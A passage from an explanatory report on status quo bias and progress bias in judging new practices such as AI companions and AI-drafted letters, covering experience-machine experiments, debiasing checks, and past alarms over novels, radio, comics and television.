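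Nebel replies that the housewife's preference is irrational because of what domination is like, not because of status quo bias. He adds that Dorsey's principle would rule out even uncontroversial reasons for keeping things as they are, such as transition costs, which exist only because people already live with the present arrangement. Erin has some reason to go on painting because she now thinks of herself as a painter, but that reason might not be strong enough if she learned that she could succeed as a dancer after all.

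The reply works well for the housewife because hardly anyone doubts that domination is bad. It helps less with a man who says a chatbot is all the company he wants, since people disagree about whether his life is bad. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) suggests relying on the person's own appraisal of the preference. The man could ask himself how he came to want so little company and whether he is glad of it. His answer would be some evidence, but a thoroughly resigned person may approve of his own resignation. The same doubt applies to people who, before chatbots existed, had nobody to talk to and said they were fine.

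### Hidden uses, irreversible steps and uncertainty

There are also reasons to keep an arrangement that nobody is attached to. Edmund Burke, a politician who opposed the French Revolution, thought old institutions held more experience than any one reformer could. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports that many writers see this distrust of abstract reasoning and an appeal to living tradition as the mark of conservatism.

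The writer G. K. Chesterton made a similar point with a story about a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. Chesterton says the reformer should first find out why somebody put it there, advice now known as "Chesterton's fence." The advice applies only until the reformer has found out. If the fence was there for cattle that the farmer sold long ago, the reformer can take it down.

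Long survival is strong evidence of a hidden use only if useless practices tend to die out. Suppose that 90% of useful customs last a century. If 60% of useless ones do too, a custom that had a 50% chance of being useful at the start has only a 60% chance after surviving that long. If just 10% of useless customs last a century, the chance is 90%. So survival is better evidence when people were free to drop the practice, could see its results, and lived in conditions much like today's. Doctors' old habit of hiding cancer diagnoses fails the second condition, because patients who didn't know they had cancer could hardly complain about not being told. The survival of handwritten condolence notes is better evidence, because nobody has to write them. Writing one makes the sender spend half an hour thinking about the person who died, which may be a use that nobody intended.

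Some steps are hard to undo, and that can be a reason to wait even when a change looks good on average. Suppose a change has a 60% chance of making a town better off by 10 units a year and a 40% chance of making it worse off by 12, and a year's experience would show which. Over ten years, a permanent change is worth 12 units on average. If the town could reverse the change after a year, it would be worth about 55. If the change is permanent but a neighbouring town is about to try it, waiting a year and copying the change only if it succeeds is worth 54. Without the neighbour, the town would learn nothing by waiting and would lose a year.

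This reason therefore applies only when a step is hard to undo and waiting will teach people something. Someone who tries an app for a week can usually delete it, but a newspaper that dismisses its illustrators may not be able to get them back. Delay can also be irreversible, since an 80-year-old widower who waits three years for better evidence about chatbots does not get those years back.

Uncertainty can justify caution even about a step that is easy to reverse. Nebel has only owned Apple computers and doesn't know what a PC would be like. He is more than satisfied, so he sticks with Apple. This is a good reason because he has plenty to lose and not much to gain. It would be weaker if he hated his computer, and weaker still if a friend offered to lend him a PC for the weekend. By the same reasoning, someone with close friends has more reason to be wary of an AI companion than someone with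 none.

### Favouring the new and forgetting that it was new

Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake, which Hofmann calls progress bias. They may prefer something partly because it is new, or compare the new thing at its best with the old one on an average day. Coca-Cola's taste tests could measure which drink people preferred, but not how they would feel about losing the old one. Benefits can also appear before harms, since a chatbot offers sympathy on the first evening but a neglected friendship may take a year to fade. Enthusiasts can check themselves by reversing Nebel's question and asking whether they would still prefer the chatbot if it had been around for fifty years and friends were the new invention.

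People also forget that familiar things were once new. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives the example of coffee, which people at first considered an unacceptable drug and some countries banned, though nobody has to argue for it now. Coffee may deserve its acceptance, but people would also have grown used to something worse.

Cohen's principle makes this problem harder. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) imagines that All Souls, Cohen's old Oxford college, starts hosting children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. If the fellows could reverse all this the next day, Cohen would surely want them to. Yet his principle gives them a reason to preserve the new All Souls, if it still has some value, and no reason to restore the old one.

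Bader shows that giving extra value to what exists can keep a mistake from being corrected. In the statue example, *David* was worth 100 plus an extra 15 for existing, so a statue worth 120 should have replaced it but one worth 110 should not. Suppose someone wrongly replaces it with the one worth 110. That statue now gets its own extra 15, for a total of 125, so the one worth 120 should no longer replace it. A society could get stuck with a second-best product in this way.

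Quigley avoids the problem because attachment to a lost thing fades slowly and attachment to its replacement takes time to grow, so the old arrangement still has the stronger claim soon after a change. This also limits how far a company can appeal to attachment in defending a recent product. Someone who has talked to a companion app every night for a year may have a real attachment to it, but his attachment gives his neighbours no reason to start using it.

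### What each practice might destroy

As Pugh and colleagues note, Cohen accepted that new valuable things can come into existence without destroying old ones, and his conservatism gives no reason to oppose those. It can even be a reason to adopt a new technology. In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher argues that some enhancements may be essential for keeping the values people already have. For example, a woman who can no longer write after a stroke might use AI to keep up a forty-year correspondence. So anyone who appeals to conservatism against an AI practice has to name the existing thing that the practice would destroy.

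Particular friendships are the obvious candidates for things worth keeping when people take up AI companions. Nebel argues that ending a friendship is bad for the friendship, even if an equally good one takes its place. A man who drops his friends for a chatbot has lost something that the chatbot's good qualities can't simply cancel out. This loss doesn't arise for a man who has no friends, and we need evidence to know how often companions lead people to drop theirs. Shared activities are more fragile than friendships because they need a minimum number of people. If a choir needs twenty singers and has twenty-one, the first to stay at home with a chatbot does little damage, but the second may force it to close.

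Generating a song with AI leaves every existing recording intact, whereas making *Eve* meant losing *David*. But generated music can threaten ways of making music, such as a wedding band that can no longer find bookings or the father's clumsy birthday songs. The father could keep his custom going by writing one song a year himself, but the band can't continue unless people hire it.

Delegated writing threatens the shared understanding that a warm letter means somebody thought about the person it was for. This is harder to protect because people who never use AI can lose it too, once their readers can no longer tell. A widow who learns that AI drafted one of her condolence notes may wonder about the other thirty. Letters written without AI could keep their meaning if senders always said when AI had helped. Otherwise, people who work hard to find the right words themselves will get less credit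 for it.

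## Other ways to check a first reaction

The reversal test needs a quantity that can go up or down, and some first reactions don't involve one. A listener who stops liking a song when he learns that it has no human singer isn't complaining about too much or too little of anything. Four other checks work without a quantity. People can swap the starting point, decide for a stranger, hide the label, or compare the new practice with an accepted one that shares the feature they dislike. Each time, they keep the thing they object to, change something that shouldn't matter, and see whether they still object.

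Philosophers have tried some of these checks on a thought experiment from the 1970s, so there are figures for how far people's answers move.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, they would plug in for life and forget having done so. Nozick assumed most people would refuse. If so, they seem to care about something besides how their lives feel from the inside. That counts against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it.

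Nozick was right that most people say they would refuse the machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the question to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine ignored the conditions, for example by worrying that it would break down. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had said that everyone else could plug in too. All the students were also living in reality when they answered, so status quo bias would have pushed them toward choosing it.

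### Swapping the starting point

The swap, mentioned with the reversal test, means asking whether people would go back if the new arrangement were already in place. The EA Forum entry *Reversal test* credits Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene with each suggesting this for the experience machine. Felipe De Brigard tried it on undergraduates, asking them to suppose that their whole lives so far had been a computer program and that they could now unplug.

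According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of students who heard nothing about their real lives wanted to leave the machine. Among those who heard that they were really inmates of a maximum security prison, 13% did. Among those who heard that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, only 50% did. De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they have had, whether or not it is real.

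Only 24 students answered each version, so the gap between 54% and 50% is one student. De Brigard did not ask his students Nozick's original question, so the 84% comes from a different university in a different country. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations give a rough estimate of the effect of an ordinary amount of bias. An option loses 17 points when its rival replaces it as the status quo, which would lower the share choosing reality from 84% to 67%. De Brigard's 54% is lower still, but with a sample that small the difference could be chance.

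The swap reverses the bias rather than removing it, so the bias now favours the machine. By the same equations, the 54% corresponds to about 65% from a neutral start, though the equations come from choices about things like investments and cars and may not carry over. The check works best when people answer from both starting points. Someone who prefers whichever life they already have is probably showing status quo bias or an attachment to that life, while someone who chooses reality both times is showing neither.

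Swapping the starting point in a thought experiment can also accidentally change other things. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), Weijers tells the story of a philosopher who learns at a conference that his life is a machine program. He takes a pill to try reality and finds it slightly duller than his usual life, with most of his friends and family missing. Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's. He concedes that the machine also seems less risky here, because the philosopher has lived in one for years without a crash. The missing friends and family are another reason to choose the machine.

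The sister could imagine that her brother has always talked to a chatbot for an hour a night and that somebody now proposes to take the chatbot away. If she would oppose that too, she has to explain why stopping is worse than never starting. She may have a good answer, since he would be used to talking to it.

### Deciding for a stranger

People who decide for somebody else have less of their own to lose. *Economic Decisions for Others* compared the two kinds of choice in three financial tasks and reports that people took more risks for another person than for themselves, which fits with weaker loss aversion. The sister could ask what she would think of a stranger who confided in a chatbot every night. If she wouldn't mind, she may be worried about her own place in her brother's life. That is a real concern, but not evidence that the chatbot harms him.

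Weijers changed Nozick's question in stages. Rewording it to remove distractions raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking students what would be best for a stranger called Boris, instead of for themselves, added 12. To make neither option Boris's status quo, Weijers then said that he had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, and that nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences had happened there. This added another 12. In this final version, 54.5% of 77 students thought that Boris should choose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's original. Results were similar in an earlier round in 2011, when 60% of 124 students favoured the machine if Boris had lived half his life in it, and 48% of 93 did if he had not.

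The rewording produced the biggest single rise, which suggests that much of the resistance to Nozick's machine had little to do with the status quo. Some of that resistance came from doubts that the machine would work.

Deciding for others can distort judgment in a different way. *Exploring How Accountability Affects the Medical Decisions We Make for Other People* describes several studies in which people chose the safer treatment for others, possibly because they feared blame. Imagining a stranger's choice also leaves out personal attachments. If a man wondering whether to leave his wife for someone slightly kinder and funnier asks what a stranger should do, he will miss the best reason to stay, which is that he loves his wife. The check therefore works better for judging whether a practice is bad for people in general than for deciding whether one person should give up something dear to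 them.

### Reality or the people in it

The philosopher Basil Smith thought De Brigard's students were protecting the friends, relatives and homes they would lose by unplugging. He tested one version in which people would have to start a new life in reality and another in which reality would contain exact copies of everyone and everything they knew. His participants were a more varied group from two countries. In the new-life version, 71% stayed in the machine, which Smith called a rational wish to hold on to valuable things.

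The Monaco result fits his explanation well. The artist's life was real and presumably more enjoyable, yet half the students turned it down, which neither a love of reality nor a love of pleasure can explain. Attachment to the people they knew could explain it, and so could status quo bias. Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may have made the bias look larger than it is, but he thinks some bias remains. He also argues that if it is rational to cling to relationships that turn out to be simulated, then hedonists should be pleased, because how life feels matters more than whether it is real. This argument seems too quick, because a person who gives up a more pleasant life to keep particular relationships isn't a hedonist either.

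Smith objected more generally that no one filling in a questionnaire is in the state of mind of a person who really faces such a choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this may be an advantage, since calmer people are likely to judge better.

Weijers then designed a test to separate attachment to family and friends from attachment to reality. He presented it in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) and again in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019). He recruited Americans online and asked them to imagine that it was 2062 and that they had tried an experience machine and found life in it far more enjoyable and varied. They could now have a permanent place in the machine. Nobody else inside would be real, but they would seem to meet improved versions of their favourite people. Of 140 participants, 42% said they should accept. A separate group of 101 read the same story,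 except that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own, so participants would have no contact with them in reality or in the machine. In this group, 68% said they should accept.

Reality was equally real in both stories, but support for it fell from 58% to 32% when the loved ones were taken out. Nearly half of the apparent preference for reality therefore seems to have been a preference for the people in it. Weijers concludes that people care more about their relationships than about reality, and that Nozick was wrong to treat reality as supremely important.

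That is probably the right reading, but a life without any family or friends is also lonelier and less pleasant, so a hedonist would expect the machine to gain support. People may also have taken their friends' decision as a recommendation. And the 58% in the first story matters as much as the 68% in the second. Most people turned down improved copies of their friends and a more enjoyable life when their real friends were still around, but accepted the copies when the alternative was to have none of these people.

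Weijers also found that, in the first story, people who were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept the machine. He tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance.

### A defence of Nozick

The philosopher Rach Cosker-Rowland points out that Boris's machine offers him much more pleasure than reality does, so someone who believes that reality matters could still think that the extra pleasure outweighs it. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Cosker-Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 participants, 73 (90%) said that he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

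Critics object that people give up nothing by choosing reality in this version, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, argue that adding a benefit with no drawback distorts people's judgment. Participants also could not answer that the two lives were equally good, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Cosker-Rowland anticipated this complaint and had asked people to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 would have said that it made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself.

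Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, also recommends comparing lives that feel identical, and takes the comparison as some reason to reject hedonism but not a decisive one. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that moral considerations bias this comparison. Only the real life contributes to the world, so people may prefer it on moral grounds when the question is which life is better for the person living it. Still, Weijers's results are compatible with Cosker-Rowland's. Nearly everyone prefers the real life when happiness is equal, so people give reality some weight, but many won't give up a lot of pleasure or all their company for it. De Brigard still doubts that refusing the machine is evidence that people value reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he attributes the refusals to risk aversion as well as status quo bias, and points to users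 of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find meaning there.

### Hiding the label

Hiding the label means judging a song, a picture or a letter without knowing who or what made it. If the radio listener enjoys a melody until he learns there was no singer and then calls it dull, the label changed his opinion. Researchers call this the label effect and have measured it for AI writing and AI art. The chocolate experiment described earlier used the same idea, with the age of the brand as the label.

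Hiding the label can show that a complaint about quality isn't really about quality, but it doesn't help when the complaint is about where something came from. The widow liked her condolence note before she learned that an AI had drafted it, and telling her to forget that wouldn't answer her complaint. The experience machine is the extreme case, because the people inside never learn that their experiences are simulated. They never complain, but that doesn't settle whether they are living well.

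The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In a second version, they are all deceiving him for their own gain, and he never finds out. The two lives feel the same to him, yet most people think the second is worse. Weijers, who defends hedonism against the experience machine thought experiment, accepts that this case seems to count against hedonism without relying on status quo bias, though he allows that it may be misleading too.

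### Comparing with an accepted practice

The sister might object that the chatbot doesn't understand what her brother tells it. His dog doesn't understand him either, so unless she also wants him to stop talking to the dog, that can't be her whole objection. She could answer that the dog doesn't pretend to understand. Her objection would then be to pretence, which is narrower and easier to examine.

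Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven made a similar comparison by replacing Nozick's machine with a pill. Only 29% of their participants would have used the machine, but 53% would have taken the pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a different thought experiment, because a pill that lifts someone's mood doesn't replace the world around them. That difference makes the comparison useful, since both the pill and the machine offer pleasure unrelated to how one's life is going, but only the machine adds a false world. Much of the resistance to the machine is therefore probably to the false world. Some may also come from unfamiliarity, since most people have taken a pill but nobody has used such a machine.

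Comparisons can also strengthen an objection. People felt sorry for men like Kagan's deceived businessman long before computers. If someone already condemns the same feature in an old practice, novelty is unlikely to be the reason it bothers them in a new one.

But an accepted practice may itself be wrong. When doctors routinely hid cancer diagnoses from patients, someone could have defended all sorts of other lies by pointing out that people accepted that one. When two judgments don't match, a person should either revise one of them or find a relevant difference between the cases. The mismatch doesn't show which judgment to revise, and people will be inclined to keep the older one because of status quo bias. Quantity can also be a relevant difference. For example, telling the dog about a bad day is different from telling nobody but the dog for two years.

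### Considering the opposite

A simpler technique, which needs no imaginary scenario, is to consider the opposite of a first reaction. People tend to read new evidence as support for what they already believe, and to look for signs that confirm their first impression of someone. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested the technique against each tendency in a separate experiment. They led some participants to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made it easier to notice, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced the bias more than the instruction to be fair did, which is useful to know because most people already believe they are being fair.

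According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, the technique may work simply because people who think of an opposing possibility average the two views, or feel less certain and choose a middle position. If so, it would also move people away from a first view that was right. In an experiment on rating suppliers, *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports that the technique lowered some inflated scores but not others.

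It is most useful as preparation for looking at evidence. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* describes it as asking, before making a judgment, how you would know if you were wrong. The sister could write down what she would expect to see if the chatbot were good for her brother, such as better sleep or more phone calls to friends, and the friend who approves of the chatbot could write down what would change his mind. Then they can both find out how the brother is doing.

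### Six questions in order

None of the writers above sets the checks out as a single procedure. The following order is this report's own.

1. What quantity is changing?
2. Would less of it also be bad?
3. If so, is there a reason to keep the present level, such as a local optimum, transition costs or something valuable that the change would destroy?
4. Does the objection survive a swapped starting point and a hidden label?
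5. Does it also condemn something we accept?
6. Is there measured harm?

Deciding for a stranger and considering the opposite aren't numbered because they can help with any of the questions. If no quantity fits the objection, the second and third questions don't apply. An objector who would welcome less of the quantity has passed the reversal test and can go straight to the fourth question.

Measured harm comes last because the earlier answers show what to measure. If the sister cares about the comfort her brother gets from other people, counting his hours on the app isn't enough. Evidence about harm can also overturn the earlier answers. An objection that began only as dislike of novelty is still correct if people who take up the practice end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. An objector who finds no harm may still think that someone has been wronged, but she has to argue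 for that directly.

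## What past alarms over novels, radio, comics and television got right and wrong

Measuring the harm a new practice does takes years, but novels, radio, comics and television have been around long enough for researchers to check some of what their critics predicted. People often call these past alarms moral panics, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the threat. That judgment requires some idea of how large the threat was, and for several of the old predictions nobody ever found out.

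### Novels and reading fever

In the eighteenth century many prominent Europeans thought the young were reading too much. History Today's *The Media's First Moral Panic* lists names they gave the condition, including reading addiction, reading rage, reading fever and reading lust. They blamed it for thrill-seeking, promiscuity and suicide.

*'This Pestiferous Reading'* (Kelly, 1985) collects British attacks on novels from magazines and moral tracts. The essayist Vicesimus Knox wrote in 1779 that if the age was more corrupt than the one before it, the spread of novels had probably contributed. A critic complained in a 1792 tract that novels made rakes attractive, and that this helped to explain a rise in prostitution, adultery and elopement. In 1797 a correspondent of the *Gentleman's Magazine* predicted that a young woman who read novels would never enjoy any other kind of book. A contributor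 to a Liverpool magazine described in 1821 a young businessman whose novel reading had bankrupted him, and two weeks later another contributor compared the habit to heavy drinking.

Kelly thinks much of this was about class. Critics associated novels with the morals of a decadent aristocracy and feared these would spread to the lower classes, so they were especially bothered that servant girls knew the fashionable romances and that a tailor's daughter talked of "swains and sentiments". Vogorinčić (2008), in *The Novel-Reading Panic in 18th-Century in England*, argues that the reaction had all the elements of a moral panic. Some contemporaries thought so too, including a reader of the *Monthly Magazine* who complained of "novellophobia" in 1797. Disapproval eased only when Walter Scott's novels won over the critics and the public.

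Knox thought novels and corruption were increasing together, but he had only assumed that corruption was increasing. None of the critics Kelly quotes compared novel readers with similar people who didn't read novels, so their claims about adultery and prostitution remain untested. The claim that novel readers would never open another kind of book was wrong, since people have read both for two centuries.

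### Werther and imitation

The most specific fear was that young men would copy the suicide in *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's 1774 novel, whose hero takes his own life because the woman he loves is engaged to someone else. Young men did copy Werther's blue coat and yellow waistcoat. According to The New World, Leipzig banned the book within months and kept the ban for fifty years, while the Bishop of Milan sent his staff to buy every copy in the city.

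Some readers probably imitated Werther's suicide. In 1777, newspapers reported the suicide of a 17-year-old in Kiel who had left the novel on his table and asked for a burial like Werther's. But a search of digitised newspapers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland produced 7,473 results, of which only a dozen were articles about particular deaths, some of them a century after the novel came out. Far more articles warned of an epidemic, including one from 1898 that put the deaths in the thousands.

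The newspapers may also have left cases out. One that reported the death in Kiel said it could describe others but did not want to cause their families more grief. No reliable suicide figures exist for the period, so historians cannot check whether suicides rose. A copy of the novel beside a body also does not show that the reader would have lived without it. A heartbroken boy might have sought the book out because it described how he already felt.

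In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips coined the term "Werther effect" for a rise in suicides after news of a suicide, and more than 150 studies have since tested for it. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined the better ones. After the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (plausible range 8% to 18%), usually measured over about a month. When reports described the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%.

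These are before-and-after comparisons, and there were signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, so the true figures may be smaller. An earlier review of 55 studies found a rise in only 36% of them. That is weaker evidence against the effect than it sounds, because a small study can easily miss a 13% rise, and counting how many studies found a rise ignores the size of each result. General coverage of suicide, rather than of celebrity suicides, had no clear effect, since each additional article was associated with a change of 0.2%, which is compatible with no change.

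There is less evidence about fiction. Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, found only two studies of suicide deaths that were sound enough for their main analysis. Both concerned *13 Reasons Why*, a 2017 Netflix series about a 17-year-old girl's suicide, and their combined estimate was an 18% rise in suicides among young people.

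Other researchers dispute that any of the rise was due to the series. An American study by Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues had found an increase among boys aged 10 to 17 after the release. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, used the same data and found that the rate for boys had risen just as much in March, the month before the study's exposure period began. Youth suicide had been climbing for years, and he thinks the earlier analysis mistook part of that trend for an effect of the series. He also thought it odd that a story about a girl would affect only boys. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that boys account for most suicide deaths at that age and could identify with the character's distress. That might explain a rise among boys, but not why it would begin in March. A Canadian study, summarised in the review *Towards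 the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, counted 40 more deaths than expected among people under 30 in Ontario but no increase in the method the series showed, which is some evidence against direct imitation.

Stories can also protect people. News reports about people who got through a suicidal crisis have been associated with a fall in suicides, and a few randomised trials suggest that such stories reduce suicidal thoughts, according to *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who decides against suicide. One of the newspapers that attacked *Werther* in 1777 doubted that bans would be enough and wanted somebody to write a novel in the same style that argued against suicide.

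The eighteenth-century critics were right that an account of a suicide can lead to others, but the best evidence comes from news reports about famous people, not from novels. Health bodies now advise journalists on how to cover a suicide instead of asking them to ignore it. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) found that after such guidelines appeared, news items were about a third more likely to leave out the method. Only three studies had looked at whether suicides fell, which is too few to tell whether they did.

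### Radio

Radio spread much faster than novels had. Americans owned 6,000 sets in 1922, 17 million in 1932 and 44 million in 1940, according to *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020), a history of worries about new media. By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had a radio, and their children listened for one to three hours a day. Sidonie Gruenberg, who directed the Child Study Association of America, wrote in 1935 that "no locks will keep this intruder out". She also noticed that parents had felt just as helpless about films, the telephone and the car.

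In 1941 Mary Preston, an American paediatrician, reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She wrote that many consumed these dramas much as an alcoholic drinks. The children who consumed most were more nervous, slept and ate worse, and had poorer general health.

Preston's comparison cannot show that radio dramas made children nervous or disturbed their sleep. Nervous children who sleep badly may listen to more radio, and so may children whose parents are out at work or too tired to put them to bed. Her measure of addiction is also doubtful. It classed more than half of children as severe addicts, so it probably measured ordinary enthusiasm. Still, a frightening serial at bedtime could well keep a child awake, and a better study might have found this. Public concern about radio drama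 faded before anyone settled the matter, and Orben suggests that many parents today would be delighted if their children swapped their phones for it.

The most famous story about radio's power, the mass panic over Orson Welles's *The War of the Worlds*, is largely a myth, although the broadcast did terrify some listeners. On 30 October 1938 the actor broadcast a version of H. G. Wells's novel as news bulletins about a Martian landing, and the next day's newspapers described a nation in panic. The psychologist Hadley Cantril later estimated that six million people had heard the play and at least a million had been frightened. But a ratings company that telephoned households that evening found only about 2% of them listening to it. Cantril's team interviewed 135 people, most of them chosen because the broadcast had upset them, so the interviews could not show how common the fright was. The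 media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow blame the story of a panic on the newspapers, which were losing advertising to radio and had reason to make it look irresponsible.

People also feared that radio would spread subversive ideas and propaganda, as Magid (2024) points out in *They Built What?!*. The evidence supports this fear. A 2015 study by Maja Adena and four other economists compared German districts with better and worse access to radio. Before 1933, broadcasts favoured the democratic government, and Nazi support grew more slowly in places that could receive them. After Hitler became chancellor and took control of the airwaves, radio helped the Nazis win votes and recruit members, and later encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The propaganda was most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where there was little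 such history.

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal. In a 2014 paper, he attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to it, or roughly 10% of the violence, including people in villages that had no reception but were near villages that did. The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed convicted perpetrators, had earlier argued that radio could not explain why most of them took part, and that pressure from other men mattered more. These findings are compatible, since Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate leaves about 90% of the violence to other causes.

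Neither study supports the fear that radio itself corrupts people. In Germany, radio slowed the Nazis' rise under one government and helped them under the next. Its effect depended on who controlled the broadcasts and what the audience already believed.

### Comics

The association that Gruenberg directed defended comic books at first. Josette Frank, who worked there, argued that children had a legitimate need for exciting characters and stories. According to the University of Minnesota Libraries, which hold the association's files, her work became an embarrassment once public opinion turned against comics, and the association eventually took a harder line on "bad comics".

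Public opinion turned against comics largely because of Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who treated troubled children. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), he used his own case studies to argue that comics caused juvenile delinquency. He also objected to what he saw as homosexuality in Batman and Robin and perversity in Wonder Woman's lasso. The US Senate held televised hearings that year, and publishers adopted the strict Comics Code, hoping to avoid harsher restrictions.

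The Code covered drug use, the punishment of criminals and respect for authority. CBLDF's *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), from a group that campaigns against the censorship of comics, reports that the Code almost destroyed horror, crime and adventure comics. Superheroes survived with changes. Batman, for instance, gained a female love interest, Batwoman.

Carol Tilley, who studies libraries and young readers, discovered the problems with Wertham's evidence by accident. She told Boing Boing (2013) that she had gone to his archive for three days to look for letters from librarians, and by the end of the first day had seen that his notes did not match his book. She found more discrepancies the more she looked, although some of the evidence was unaltered. According to the Illinois News Bureau, the University of Illinois's press office, she found that Wertham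 had changed children's ages, distorted what they said, and left out other possible causes of their troubles. Tilley concluded in *Seducing the Innocent* (2012) that he had "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence" (quoted in the SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric*).

Even honest case notes would not have proved Wertham's point. If 90% of all children read comics in 1950, about 90 of every 100 delinquents would have read them even if comics had no effect. A psychiatrist who saw only delinquents would also have needed to know how many well-behaved children read the same titles. Leaving out other causes, such as a violent father, made this worse because comics then looked like the only explanation.

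Still, Tilley's discovery shows that Wertham had not established his case, not that he was wrong. Some crime and horror comics were gruesome and sold to young children, and a few of those children may have had nightmares or worse. The Code then removed the comics that critics feared most, which made it almost impossible to learn how they would have affected the children who grew up afterwards. The alarm itself did measurable damage by wiping out whole genres and the jobs of people who wrote and drew them.

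### Television and children's minds

Scientists played a larger part in the arguments over television than in earlier ones. Orben describes how a US government task force called television violence a major contributory factor in American violence. An important British study by Hilde Himmelweit and colleagues had already found that television neither made children more aggressive nor dominated their lives. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* warned professionals not to play down television's effects just because the literature lacked solid statistical evidence. Missing evidence does not prove safety, but the same argument could have been made against novels.

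Critics also held that television stunted children's minds, and many people blamed it for the fall in verbal scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, during the 1970s. This is Knox's argument again, except that this decline had been measured. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) point out that most research compared children who watched a lot with children who watched little. In their own data, almost every characteristic that predicted test scores also predicted viewing hours. By choosing which characteristics to control for, they could make television look clearly harmful or clearly beneficial.

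Researchers studying the effects of television made use of the fact that American cities received it at different times between the early 1940s and the mid-1950s. This was partly because the government stopped issuing licences from 1948 to 1952 while it sorted out interference between stations. In 1965 a national survey tested more than 300,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12, who were born between 1948 and 1954.

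If one city got television in 1948 and another got it in 1954, pupils in all three grades in the first city had television available from birth. In the second city, the sixth-graders did too, but the twelfth-graders had none until they were about six. If television damages young children, the twelfth-graders in the second city should do well compared with the sixth-graders there, and the first city should show no such gap. Comparing grades within each city removes the effect of anything that makes the whole city better or worse at tests, and comparing that gap across cities removes differences that affect a grade everywhere.

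Gentzkow and Shapiro found no sign of damage. They estimated that each extra year with a television at home before the age of seven raised average test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero, and they could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03. Reading and general knowledge seemed to benefit most (0.06 and 0.07 a year), but these gains were only marginally significant. Television also had no consistent bad effect on time spent on homework or on how much schooling pupils wanted. For comparison, an American preschool programme for poor children raised scores by about 0.25 standard deviations per year of attendance.

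Even so, a loss of 0.03 standard deviations a year would come to 0.15 over five preschool years if it kept adding up, which is a little over two IQ points. Parents might care about a loss of that size, though it isn't a disaster. The five-year estimate is an extrapolation, because the differences in exposure that Gentzkow and Shapiro could use were mostly about a year or less.

The average effect was small, but it varied between families. The gains in verbal skills, reading and general knowledge were largest for children from homes where English was not the main language, children whose mothers had not finished high school, and non-white children. For children with highly educated parents, the effect was smaller and may have been negative. Gentzkow and Shapiro explain that television's effect depends on what it replaces. A child learns new words from an hour of television that replaces an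 hour with little conversation, but learns less than they otherwise would if it replaces a parent reading aloud.

A 1959 survey measured what television replaced by comparing two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had it. First-graders in the town with television watched about 100 minutes a day. They spent 35 fewer minutes than those in the other town listening to the radio, 33 fewer playing, 20 fewer reading and watching films, and 13 fewer sleeping, which together nearly equal their viewing time. About a third of that time came from radio, which critics had seen as a threat to childhood twenty years earlier. The lost sleep and play are closer to what critics feared.

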